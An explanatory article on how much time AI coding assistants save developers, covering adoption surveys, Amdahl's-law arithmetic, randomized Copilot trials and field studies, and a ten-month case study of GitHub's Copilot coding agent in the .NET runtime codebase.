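# Where AI coding assistants save developers time, and what they cost in skill and enjoyment

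## What coding assistants do, and how saved time is counted

AI coding assistants help people write and change software using a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to continue the text it is given. Some suggest the next few lines while a developer types. Others take a written instruction, search the existing code, edit several files and run tests. GitHub Copilot, the first to become widely used, came out in June 2022, and by mid-2026 a majority of professional developers were using more capable successors. Estimates of how these tools affect developers' time range from large savings to a loss, depending on the task, the developer and what the researchers count. The tools also change what developers practise each day, which can affect their skill and the enjoyment many get from programming by hand.

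### One change, from request to release

Suppose a web shop prints an order date as 03/04/2026. A customer in London reads it as 3 April, a customer in New York reads it as March 4, and one of them complains. The fix changes one line of code, but it goes through a series of steps that *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes as a software team's typical workflow.

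The complaint becomes an *issue*, an entry in a shared list where developers describe a task and discuss what it requires. Once they agree to write the month out as a word, one developer takes the issue and opens a *branch*, a parallel copy of the codebase (all the files that make up the program) that can be changed without affecting anyone else's work. The developer finds the line that formats the date, changes it and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the software still works as it should. The developer then saves the edit as a *commit*, a set of related changes with a short description, which anyone can later undo as a unit.

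The developer then opens a *pull request* to tell the rest of the team that the change is ready to read. In *code review*, another developer reads it and approves it or asks for more work. The reviewer might remember that invoices use the same date function, and that an accounting program relies on the old format. Pointing this out takes a minute, but sorting it out may take an afternoon. After approval, somebody *merges* the branch into the main version of the code. The customer in New York doesn't see the word "April" until the team later packages the main version as a *release*, with a version number and a list of what is new.

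Typing the new line was a tiny part of this work, so a tool can speed up typing without speeding up the whole job much.

### Three generations of tools

Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, based on the code and comments around the cursor. The developer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. In the shop's case, autocomplete could fill in the new date format once the developer had found the right line. Chatbots arrived soon afterwards, with ChatGPT in November 2022. They could explain unfamiliar code or draft a function, but developers typically had to copy the answer into their files themselves.

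From early 2025, several products could also find the code to change. A developer types "show order dates with the month as a word", and a coding agent searches the codebase, edits files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. The developer watches, approves or rejects the edits, and remains responsible for the result. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the code editor Cursor can all work this way. Demirer and colleagues call such tools "sync agents" because the developer and the tool work at the same time.

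An agent can also work alone. In May 2025 GitHub introduced an agent that developers can assign issues to, as they would a colleague. The agent starts up on a remote machine, edits the code, runs the tests and puts its commits into a draft pull request. The developer gets a notification when there is something to review. The boundary with supervised agents is blurry, since Claude Code and Codex can run either way. In practice, the difference is how large a task the developer hands over and how closely they watch.

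Each generation of coding assistants helps with later steps in the process from issue to release. In the scheme that Demirer and colleagues use, autocomplete helps only with writing lines of code. A supervised agent writes lines and whole files, and gives some help with commits and pull requests, for instance by summarising what changed. An agent working alone also produces the commits and pull requests. No tool in the scheme helps with releases. They assume that when an agent's work needs review, it has no value until a person has reviewed it, though a team may merge code without reading it.

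### How widely developers use them

Agents have become the usual form of AI help, though surveys differ on how many developers use them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers for *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, found much lower use in *Agents on a leash* (2026). Of its 1,100 respondents in late April, 59% used agents at work at all and 37% used them daily.

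Timing probably explains little of that gap. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that in the site's far larger annual survey, 66% of AI users used agents and 63% used chatbots. The consultancy Ardan Labs, in *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026), reports that 83% of respondents use some AI tool at work, which would put agent use at about 55% of all respondents. The mix of jobs doesn't explain the gap either, because the figure for full-stack developers in the April poll was also 59%. The way each company finds its respondents may matter more. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), Stack Overflow's respondents choose to take part and hear of the survey mainly through the site itself. JetBrains sets quotas by region and reweights its answers, but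 it too depends on who is willing to reply. It is safe to say that more than half of developers use agents, and nine in ten is possible.

Fewer developers let agents work alone. Stack Overflow reports that in the April poll, 63% rarely or never let an agent run fully on autopilot, and 60% blocked agents from making system changes without approval. In the annual results, Stack Overflow (2026) found that 48% trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, while under 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. JetBrains counts local and remote agents together, so its 90% does not show how many developers let agents work unsupervised. The headline figures no longer report autocomplete separately.

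Agents also write a large part of the code. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), developers estimated that, on average, agents wrote about 47% of their code entirely, while people wrote 38% with some AI help and 27% by hand. These shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints. DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, reports in *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) that the share of code written by AI rose from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 52% in the second quarter of 2026.

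None of this measures how much time developers saved. An agent can write half the code without speeding up the slow parts of the job. According to Stack Overflow, developers mostly use AI to generate code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

### Boilerplate, refactoring and migration

Three kinds of coding work recur in studies of these tools. The examples below are all written in Python.

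*Boilerplate* is code whose form convention largely fixes, so that writing it takes time but few decisions. This function only hands back a stored e-mail address:

```python
def get_email(self):
    return self._email
```

A program that stores twenty facts about each customer may need twenty functions like it.

*Refactoring* changes the structure of code without changing what it does. Here a developer has moved two conditions into a function with a readable name:

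```python
if user.age >= 18 and user.has_ticket: admit(user)   # before
if may_enter(user): admit(user)                      # after
```

When a developer replaces nine copies of an access rule with one, the same people get in as before. The change saves time later, when the rule changes and the developer has only one copy to edit.

*Migration* moves a codebase to a new library, language, version or data type through many similar edits. When Python 3 replaced Python 2, the command for opening a web address moved:

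```python
page = urllib2.urlopen(address)          # before, Python 2
page = urllib.request.urlopen(address)   # after, Python 3
```

One such edit is trivial. A large company may have thousands, with a few awkward exceptions scattered among them.

### Three ways to measure a gain

The most direct way to measure saved time is to time developers on the same task, or comparable ones, with and without the tool. In a randomized trial, researchers assign the tool to developers or tasks by chance, so that the fast programmers do not all end up in one group. The weakness of this method is that a timed task needs a clear end, so experimenters tend to choose small, self-contained jobs and may stop timing before anyone has reviewed or maintained the code.

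The percentage of time saved differs from the percentage gain in speed. A developer who needs 50% less time works twice as fast, a 100% gain in speed, while one who needs 20% less time works 25% faster.

Another approach is to count output: lines, commits, pull requests or releases per week. Companies already have these numbers, and they come from real work. But the units vary in size, since a pull request might correct a date or rewrite a checkout page, and developers can have an agent produce extra lines with almost no effort. The result also depends heavily on which unit is counted. Demirer and colleagues found far larger gains in lines of code than in releases.

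Measured gains depend just as much on who is compared. *AI-assisted engineering* (Reock, 2026), a DX report on close to 500 companies, found that developers who used AI daily merged a median of 2.4 pull requests a week, 60% more than the 1.5 merged by non-users. Yet when DX followed pull requests over time, from November 2024 to February 2026, the increase was only 10–15%. Productive developers may use AI more, in which case much of the 60% difference existed before they started using it.

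The easiest way to measure saved time is to ask developers. Those in the same DX data estimated that AI saved them 3.9 hours a week on average, and daily users estimated 4.7. A survey can cover work that isn't logged, such as understanding a colleague's code. Its weakness is that respondents have to compare the week they had with an imagined week without AI. DX lists response bias among the limits of its figures, and METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has measured a wide gap between how fast experienced developers thought they worked and how fast they did.

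The size of a reported gain depends partly on how researchers measured it. *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (Bhati, 2026) compared only four studies and found the largest effects in controlled experiments, and smaller ones where researchers counted pull requests inside companies.

### From one task to the whole job

Suppose a trial shows that a tool makes coding five times faster. The effect on the whole job depends on how much of the job was coding. Let the job take 1 unit of time, let *s* be the share that the tool speeds up, and let *k* be how many times faster that share becomes. The untouched part still takes 1 − *s*. The rest now takes *s*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

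speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. With *s* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, the new time is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76 of the old time, and the speed-up is 1/0.76, or about 1.32. Even if coding took no time, the rest of the job would still take 0.7, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

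| Share of the job sped up (*s*) | Twice as fast (*k* = 2) | Five times as fast (*k* = 5) | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.54 | 2.27 | 3.33 |

Beyond a certain point, a coding assistant saves more time by helping with more of the job than by doing the same part faster. If it makes half the job five times faster, the whole job goes 1.67 times as fast, compared with 1.43 times if it makes 30% of the job instantaneous. This is why agents that also write tests and prepare pull requests could save more time.

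The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which may not be true. If review took 20% of the original time and grows by half because there is more code to read, the new time in the worked example rises from 0.76 to 0.86 and the speed-up drops to 1.16. Demirer and colleagues find a similar limit using a more general model of software production. In their model, the gain is limited no matter how much code is produced, as long as code cannot replace the human work in later stages.

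The value of *s* is hard to determine. The 0.3 above is an assumed round number to keep the arithmetic simple. JetBrains asks what share of the code comes from agents, and Stack Overflow asks how many hours a day people use AI, but neither answer gives the share of the week that developers spent writing code before they used AI. That share also varies by job. Reock points out that staff engineers, who rank above senior engineers, spend much of their time mentoring and reviewing.

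The formula is still useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. If developers save 3.9 hours in a 40-hour week, as they say they do, the same work would have taken 43.9 hours without AI, so the overall speed-up is about 1.10. If 30% of those 43.9 hours had been coding, coding became about 1.4 times faster, well short of five times. That overall speed-up is close to the 10–15% rise in pull requests, though the agreement may be partly luck, since many developers already had autocomplete when that count began in late 2024. For now, the tools can't speed up much of the remaining week. Reock says meetings and waiting for automated builds and tests still take up more of developers' time than AI saves them.

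## Writing routine code: the GitHub Copilot trials

Amdahl's law does not determine how much faster the coding itself becomes. The speed-up should be largest for boilerplate, and the first researchers to time developers with an assistant chose a task similar to boilerplate. Most of the evidence concerns GitHub Copilot, which in its first years was mainly an autocomplete tool.

Take the web shop again. Its website needs an *endpoint*, an address where the program answers one kind of request, in this case for a single order. With two common Python libraries, it might look like this:

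```python
@app.get("/orders/{order_id}")
def get_order(order_id: int, db: Session = Depends(get_db)):
    order = db.get(Order, order_id)
    if order is None:
        raise HTTPException(status_code=404)
    return order
```

The endpoints for customers and invoices would look almost the same apart from the names. A model's training data contain many functions like these, and *Evolving with AI* (2026), an analysis of developers' logs, notes that assistants often supply boilerplate and common patterns derived from such data. The developer has little to decide, since by convention a missing order gets the error code 404. Most mistakes also show up quickly. A misspelt name crashes the first test, and anyone who has read fifty such functions will notice an odd line.

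Omissions are harder to notice. This code doesn't check whether the person requesting an order is allowed to see it, so unless another part of the program does, a customer could read a stranger's order by guessing its number.

### When a suggestion saves time

Using an assistant takes time as well. Let *h* be the time a developer needs to write the code by hand. With the tool, the developer spends *p* on prompting, *w* on waiting and *c* on checking. If the result is wrong, which happens with probability *q*, repairing it takes a further *r*. On average, the tool saves time only if

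*p* + *w* + *c* + *q* × *r* < *h*

The numbers below are invented to show how the condition works. The unusual algorithm might pack orders into delivery vans under rules unique to this shop.

| Minutes | Standard endpoint | Unusual algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (*p*) | 2 | 10 |
| Waiting (*w*) | 1 | 2 |
| Checking (*c*) | 4 | 30 |
| Expected repair (*q* × *r*) | 10% × 10 = 1 | 50% × 50 = 25 |
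| Total with the tool | 8 | 67 |
| By hand (*h*) | 20 | 60 |

The tool saves 12 minutes on the endpoint but adds 7 to the algorithm. Reliability hardly matters for the endpoint, which would take 17 minutes even if the code were wrong every time, compared with 20 without the tool. For the algorithm, the tool saves time only if the chance of an error is below 36%. A better model could get well below that. But even with a perfect model, a developer who kept checking as carefully would still have 42 minutes of work, because checking an unfamiliar algorithm means working out why it is correct, which is much of the work of writing it.

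Repair time is the hardest term to estimate. An error missed in the check may surface months later and take a colleague an afternoon to fix, while the developer who accepted the code remembers the job as quick. Autocomplete also shows suggestions the developer didn't ask for, and the time spent reading the bad ones is wasted.

### How long developers spend checking

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured several of these drawbacks. They gave 21 programmers a coding task of about 20 minutes, using the August 2022 version of Copilot. Right afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of the session and labelled what they had been doing throughout.

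The programmers spent 22.4% of the session on average checking suggestions, more than on any other activity. They spent 14% writing new code and 4.2% waiting for suggestions. Checking, waiting, writing prompts and editing Copilot's output together took just over half of the session.

Programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion first and checked it later, for instance because the editor colours accepted code but shows suggestions in plain grey. For these suggestions, counting the later checking raised the average checking time from about 3 seconds to 15. The programmers later edited 53% of them, compared with 18% of the suggestions they had checked before accepting. A company that looks only at how many suggestions its developers accept, and how fast, will therefore underestimate the time they spend checking and editing code.

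None of the 21 participants worked without Copilot, so the study measures the time spent using it but not *h*, which the condition also requires. Seventeen thought they had finished faster. The percentages also come from using autocomplete on short, assigned tasks, and the balance could be quite different for someone reviewing an agent's edits to ten files.

### Two timed trials

The best-known estimate of the time saved comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Everyone had to use JavaScript to write a small web server, a program that takes a request for a page and returns the page or the right error code. The instructions listed which code to return in each case, and participants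 could see the twelve automated tests that their server had to pass. Timing stopped when the server first passed them all. Faster participants earned more, from $20 to $160.

Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the other group took. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. It also leaves out a quarter of the participants, since only 35 in each group completed the task and the survey.

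The task was close to ideal for the tool. Simple web servers are a standard programming exercise, the instructions left few decisions open, and the tests checked much of the work. Nobody had to fit the server into an existing codebase or pass a code review. Peng and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code, and they warn that the gain may differ for other tasks. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

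Google's researchers based a new task on that one, making it closer to a company's daily work. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which 96 Google engineers had to add a logging service to unfamiliar code spread over ten files, and update the tests and build files to match. Half of them used three AI features: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to its new surroundings, and one that edits code from a written instruction. They took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the other half.

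After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and earlier use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the time spent on the task by about 21%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 40% less time to 3% more, so the trial can't quite rule out no effect. They think the result differs from the Copilot trial's mainly because full-time Google engineers differ from freelancers on Upwork. The tasks also differed, and two trials aren't enough to separate the two explanations. The Copilot trial's result looks like an upper end, since the review *Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that every later study of a broader population found a smaller effect.

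### Field experiments at three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers doing their normal work. The manufacturer gave everyone access within about six weeks, in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

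| Company | Developers | Experiment | Extra pull requests among users | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Sept 2022 – Apr 2023 | 27% | 13 |
| Accenture | 320 | July – Dec 2023 | 18% | 19 |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | Sept – Oct 2023 | 54% | 43 |
| Combined | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26% | 10 |

The 95% interval for the combined gain, about two standard errors to either side, runs from 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero by itself. The combined figure weights each company's result by its precision, so Microsoft's gets nearly two-thirds of the weight.

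The estimates are so uncertain partly because many developers ignored the offer of Copilot. Across the three companies, 30–40% of developers never tried it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of invited developers had signed up after two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised this to 42.5%, but by April developers in the control group were asking for Copilot too, and Microsoft ended the experiment early.

Low take-up also makes the effect harder to estimate. Developers chose whether to use Copilot, so comparing users with non-users would have undone the randomization. Cui and colleagues instead compared everyone Microsoft had invited with everyone it had not, and divided the difference by the gap in take-up between the two groups. Over the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, invited developers completed 3.9% more pull requests, with a standard error of 3.8 points. For most of that time few of them were using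 Copilot, so the difference implies a gain of about 22% for each user. The division enlarges the standard error along with the estimate. The 27% in the table comes from a longer period, with more weight on the weeks when take-up differed most.

Two further results in the paper point to a smaller gain. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Copilot users in that trial completed 39% fewer pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points, and including the trial lowers the combined gain to 21%. The researchers also compared developers before and after they started using Copilot, without relying on the random assignment. This gave an increase of only 6%, with a much smaller standard error, but it could be misleading if developers tended to start using Copilot when their workload was changing anyway. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence that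 autocomplete raised output in real jobs, but weak evidence of how much.

The results for code quality were mixed. Microsoft's reviewers approved a larger share of pull requests after developers adopted Copilot. A build is an attempt to turn the code into a program that runs, and the share of builds that succeeded at Accenture fell by 17%.

### The same engineer in heavy and light weeks

Once nearly every developer had an assistant, companies could no longer run such trials easily, and researchers turned to records of ordinary use. Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot*, followed 25 users and 14 non-users for two years at NAV IT, the technology department of Norway's welfare administration. The users made more commits than the non-users, but they had already done so before Copilot arrived, and their activity didn't change significantly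 after they adopted it. (With 39 people, the study could easily have missed a modest gain.)

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, avoided the problem by comparing each engineer with himself or herself. They had 43 weeks of data, from February to December 2025, on 16,223 Microsoft engineers. For each week they counted the pull requests an engineer opened and completed within 28 days, and sorted the engineer's Copilot use into four levels. In simplified form, their model is

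ln(expected pull requests) = engineer + week + *a* × coding hours + *b* × browser hours + Copilot level

The engineer term accounts for whatever stays the same about a person, such as skill or role. The week term accounts for holidays and anything else that affects everyone at once. The two terms for hours account for busy weeks, when an engineer might both use Copilot more and finish more work. The last term estimates the remaining difference associated with Copilot use. For heavy use it was 0.340. Because the model uses logarithms, this corresponds to e^0.340 = 1.405 times as many pull requests as in a week without Copilot, or 40.5% more. Light use was associated with 21% more and moderate use with 39% more.

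If Copilot caused all of this, the average gain over all weeks, including the one-third of weeks when engineers didn't use it, would be about 23%, which is close to the combined figure from the field experiments.

Heilman and colleagues ran seven tests of other explanations. One measured engineers' use of Microsoft's AI features in Word, Excel and similar programs instead of Copilot for code, to see whether engineers finish more in weeks when they are keen on AI. The association almost vanished. An engineer's Copilot use also predicted little about teammates' output, which it would have predicted if team deadlines were raising both Copilot use and output. The increase in pull requests was steepest for those that touched seven or more files, at 70% in heavy weeks, which suggests that engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. The association grew stronger when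 changes to documentation and configuration files were left out.

This kind of test can't rule out the effect of weeks when the work happened to suit Copilot. An engineer who has to write six near-identical endpoints will probably use Copilot a lot that week and finish many pull requests, but would have finished many without it. An engineer who spends the week hunting one obscure bug will probably use it less and finish fewer. The researchers acknowledge that easier tasks or bursts of motivation could account for part of the result.

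Their measure of use is also a problem, because it counts suggestions along with prompts and acceptances. Autocomplete makes suggestions while an engineer types, so an hour of steady writing scores higher than an hour of reading in the same editor. When they counted days of use instead, weeks of heavy use had 54% more pull requests, but they say that measure largely tracks days spent coding. Holding coding hours fixed creates a bias in the other direction, because the model then leaves out any hours that Copilot saved. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

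### Junior and senior developers

The early Copilot trials suggested that less experienced developers gained more. Peng and colleagues found this among their freelancers, though the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the Microsoft experiment, Cui and colleagues estimated that Copilot increased completed pull requests by 39% for developers with below-average time at the company and by 13% for those who had been there longer. The estimates by job level were 40% for junior developers and 7% for senior ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the differences in commits and builds were in the same direction. Newer employees were also more likely to adopt Copilot and to keep using it.

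In Google's trial, by contrast, senior engineers seemed to gain more, but the difference was so small relative to the noise that it is almost no evidence of a real effect. Paradis and colleagues give a plausible reason why senior engineers might gain more, which is that a developer working on a complex task needs skill to judge and correct what the tool produces.

The break-even condition allows for both patterns. Beginners take longer to write code by hand, which raises *h* and leaves more time to save, but they also check code more slowly and miss more errors. The first effect should be larger for an endpoint with good tests, while the second might be larger for the van-packing algorithm. An expert working on familiar code has a low *h*, which may help explain why experienced maintainers took 19% longer with AI in a METR trial.

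With coding agents, gains at Microsoft were larger for junior and senior staff than for those in between. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers there who began using Claude Code or GitHub's equivalent in January 2026, when Copilot had long been available. Over four months, these engineers merged about 24% more pull requests than the trend among non-users predicted. In weeks with three days of use, mid-level engineers merged 21% more than in weeks without the tools, and both junior engineers and senior managers gained more than that. People with the shortest and the longest service also gained more than those in between, though the newest were probably still settling in, which would have raised their output anyway.

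In a survey accompanying the study, developers said the agents wrote "boilerplate plumbing" and repetitive tests faster, work that many are glad to hand over. One developer thought the tools suited senior developers best, because they can split a job into pieces and judge the results, and doubted that juniors could use them as effectively.

A junior developer's gain may also come partly from extra work by a senior colleague. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) split contributors into four groups by how active they were before Copilot. Afterward, only the most active group reviewed pull requests in significantly more codebases. If seniors are catching errors that juniors let through, they spend some of the repair time in the break-even condition.

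Larger gains per task did not lead companies to hire more juniors either. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) studied 5,414 large firms whose contract reviews with GitHub fell at different times, for reasons unrelated to Copilot. A review made a firm more likely to buy the tool, so the timing worked somewhat like random assignment. Firms that adopted Copilot because of an earlier review hired roughly 40% fewer junior software engineers per quarter a year later, while their hiring of experienced engineers held steady.

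## Small fixes, tests and clean-up: ten months of a coding agent in .NET

In the Copilot trials, developers wrote code with a tool's help. A coding agent works alone, while the developer describes the task and judges the result. Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) is an unusually detailed record of this arrangement. It covers every pull request that GitHub's Copilot coding agent made in dotnet/runtime between 19 May 2025, when the agent launched, and 22 March 2026. This public codebase is the core of .NET, Microsoft's platform for building and running programs. It has about 14 million lines in 57,000 files, and a mistake there can affect millions of developers and their customers.

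The agent made 878 pull requests. Maintainers, the people with the right to approve changes, merged 535, closed 253 without merging and had yet to decide on the other 90. The merge rate for decided pull requests was 67.9%, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own engineers and 79.7% for outside contributors. The gap is a poor measure of ability, because engineers keep the harder work for themselves and give the agent more limited tasks. Most of the engineers' own pull requests also involved AI by the end of the period.

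This merge rate is typical for the agent. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) found that 69% of the 7,581 pull requests Copilot made for assigned issues in 1,602 public projects were merged. The numbers for popular Python projects in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also work out to 69% for Copilot, compared with about 85% for people.

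### From an issue to a merged change

A maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, often with a note on the likely cause or the desired fix. The agent writes a plan and a checklist in its draft pull request and works through them on its own. A reviewer then comments on the result. According to Sohail and colleagues, a comment that tags the agent starts a new working session, but the agent ignores comments without the tag. In their data, the first session took a median of 15 minutes and usually contained most of the work.

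In .NET, 30% of the agent's merged pull requests either received no human comments or needed no more commits after the first one. Another 34% needed one to three more commits, and the rest needed more than that. Reviewers often made corrections themselves when that was quicker than explaining them. People added commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, while 10% of those written by people had commits from someone other than the author.

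Pull requests with human commits succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 55% for those without. Maintainers are more likely to repair a change they already want to keep, so the gap does not establish that human help made weak pull requests succeed.

### A ten-minute review and an abandoned change

On a Saturday in October 2025, Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who wrote the account, assigned more than 20 issues to the coding agent from his phone while at a children's birthday party. By evening he had reviewed 22 pull requests.

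One issue concerned .NET's code for JSON, a common text format for data. Lookups sometimes failed when two threads (parts of a program running at the same time) both used a method that set up an object's internal dictionary. Toub described the cause he suspected and a rough fix in the assignment. The agent confirmed the cause, wrote the fix and added a test to catch the bug if it came back. The review took about ten minutes, mostly for two small clean-up suggestions.

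Prompting and checking, which both count in the break-even condition for autocomplete, took little time here because an expert had already worked out what the right answer should look like. Toub doesn't say how long that diagnosis took, and it may have been the hardest part of the job.

Another issue was a proposal to use BCrypt, a cryptography library built into Windows, in an internal function that computes SHA-1, a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Other operating systems lack BCrypt, so .NET needed different code for each. The agent's first attempt used a confusing set of `#if` conditions, which tell the compiler to include a line only on certain systems. Getting the code into separate files took several rounds of comments. The agent ran on Linux, so it could not test the Windows version. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which somebody then had to investigate. After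 more than 20 commits, the maintainers gave up on the change and closed it.

The JSON bug had a definite fix that a test could confirm, but the BCrypt change required decisions about how to organise code across operating systems and how much extra file size was acceptable. Toub concluded that the agent was excellent at making well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems and relatively poor at designing solutions.

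A third case from that day shows that the developer doesn't need to know the answer already. The bug was in a part of the pattern-matching code that Toub knew less well, and he thought it would have taken him hours, maybe a day, to find. The agent found it and proposed a one-line fix with tests, which he reviewed in five minutes.

### Success by type of task

Two studies of public projects allow a comparison by type of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,156 closed pull requests by five agents that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) used the whole collection from which these came, 33,596 pull requests up to July 2025, and gives separate rates for Copilot. The categories match only roughly.

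| Type of task | Copilot agent in .NET | Five agents, reviewed pull requests | Copilot agent, all pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up or routine upkeep | 84.7% | 84.0% | 44% |
| Tests | 75.6% | 61.5% | 37% |
| Refactoring | 69.7% | 71.2% | 48% |
| Bug fixes | 69.4% | 66.0% | 42% |
| Documentation | 68.1% | 82.1% | 61% |
| New features | 64.5% | 66.1% | 38% |
| Performance | 54.5% | 55.4% | 27% |

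The rates in the last two columns are not comparable. Copilot's overall rate is 43% in the full collection and 68% in the filtered one, largely because many of its pull requests never got a reviewer's attention. The order within each column is more informative. Performance work comes last in all three, and new features are in the lower half. In .NET, only clean-up is clearly above the average, and the categories in the middle of the column are too close to rank.

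Tests did well in .NET but poorly in the other two columns. Sohail and colleagues, whose data begin in August 2025, found that test pull requests were merged more often than average, so the agent may have improved. Documentation and routine upkeep also did well in their data, while bug fixes and performance work did worse. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a similar divide in Python projects, where small operational changes did best and writing new functions was among the weakest categories.

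Clear tasks are probably easier for the agent, but the rates also depend on reviewers. Pinna and colleagues note that projects may review documentation less strictly. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a project's history with agents was a better predictor of whether it accepted a performance fix than almost anything they measured about the fix itself.

Qi and colleagues also re-ran 30 merged performance fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed speed-up, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the program did on inputs that its tests did not cover. Some fixes in their wider sample had received little scrutiny. When the person running the agent also merged its work, they usually did so within an hour and without written comment.

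A merge in .NET is stronger evidence. Only 2.6% of the agent's merged pull requests went in within an hour, and the maintainers accept no performance change without measurements. They have told the agent how to call a bot that runs speed tests on dedicated machines. Other projects seem to have become stricter too. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the rate for pull requests written by people.

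### Clear scope and length

Small changes did best in .NET, but the success rate did not keep falling as changes grew.

| Lines changed | Merged | Closed without merging | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| 11–50 | 150 | 45 | 77% |
| 51–100 | 78 | 26 | 75% |
| 101–500 | 126 | 71 | 64% |
| 501–1,000 | 30 | 14 | 68% |
| Over 1,000 | 23 | 9 | 72% |

Another 56 pull requests contained no change, either because the developer dropped the task or because there was nothing left to fix. They count as failures in the headline success rate, which would be 73% without them.

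Microsoft attributes the pattern to the scope of the changes. Many of the longest changes were mechanical, while those of 101 to 500 lines more often involved several parts that had to work together. In one long change, the agent removed conditions for outdated .NET versions from 112 files, adding 316 lines and deleting 2,404. Toub could describe the whole job as one rule with a few variations, so a reviewer mainly had to check the rule and look for exceptions. Companies have since applied the same idea to migrations across thousands of files. A reviewer of 200 lines of new, interacting code has to check each line, because each can be wrong for a different reason.

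The explanation is plausible, but the table is weak evidence for it. With only 32 decided cases, the true rate for the longest changes could be from about 56% to 87%, so the apparent recovery may be chance. The drop from short changes to those of 101 to 500 lines is too large to be chance. Length itself probably matters too, since *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) found that larger agent changes were less likely to be merged even after accounting for which agent made them and how much reviewers engaged.

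### Two-thirds of the new code was tests

The agent's merged pull requests added over 95,000 lines. Tests made up 65.7% of those lines, and code that .NET itself runs made up 29.6%, or about 28,000 lines. In a sample of 500 merged pull requests by people, tests made up 49.9% of the added lines. The agent's share is higher partly because maintainers give it more tests to write.

As with boilerplate, the agent can follow the pattern of existing tests, but a test's value depends on choosing what to check. The agent tended to write too many tests at first, and reviewers had to remove redundant ones. It also sometimes wrote tests that treated a bug as correct behaviour. Such a test is worse than none, because it fails when someone fixes the bug.

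Repeated requests did not always help either. Toub asked the agent to bring one library's test coverage (the share of its code that tests run) as close to 100% as possible. The first attempt reached 71.8%. After four more requests, one of which set a target of 90%, coverage was 75.1%.

### Written instructions and access to tools

At first, the agent submitted changes it could not compile. It worked in a sealed environment whose firewall blocked the packages that .NET needs, and it had no instructions for building the code. The changes were public, and people on Hacker News and Reddit mocked them.

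The team opened the firewall and wrote an instruction file that the agent reads before each task. The file lists the right build commands and explains conventions that a newcomer wouldn't guess, such as not testing the exact wording of error messages, because .NET translates some of them. The success rate was 38% before the first of these changes and 69% afterwards, and Microsoft concludes that preparation matters more than the model.

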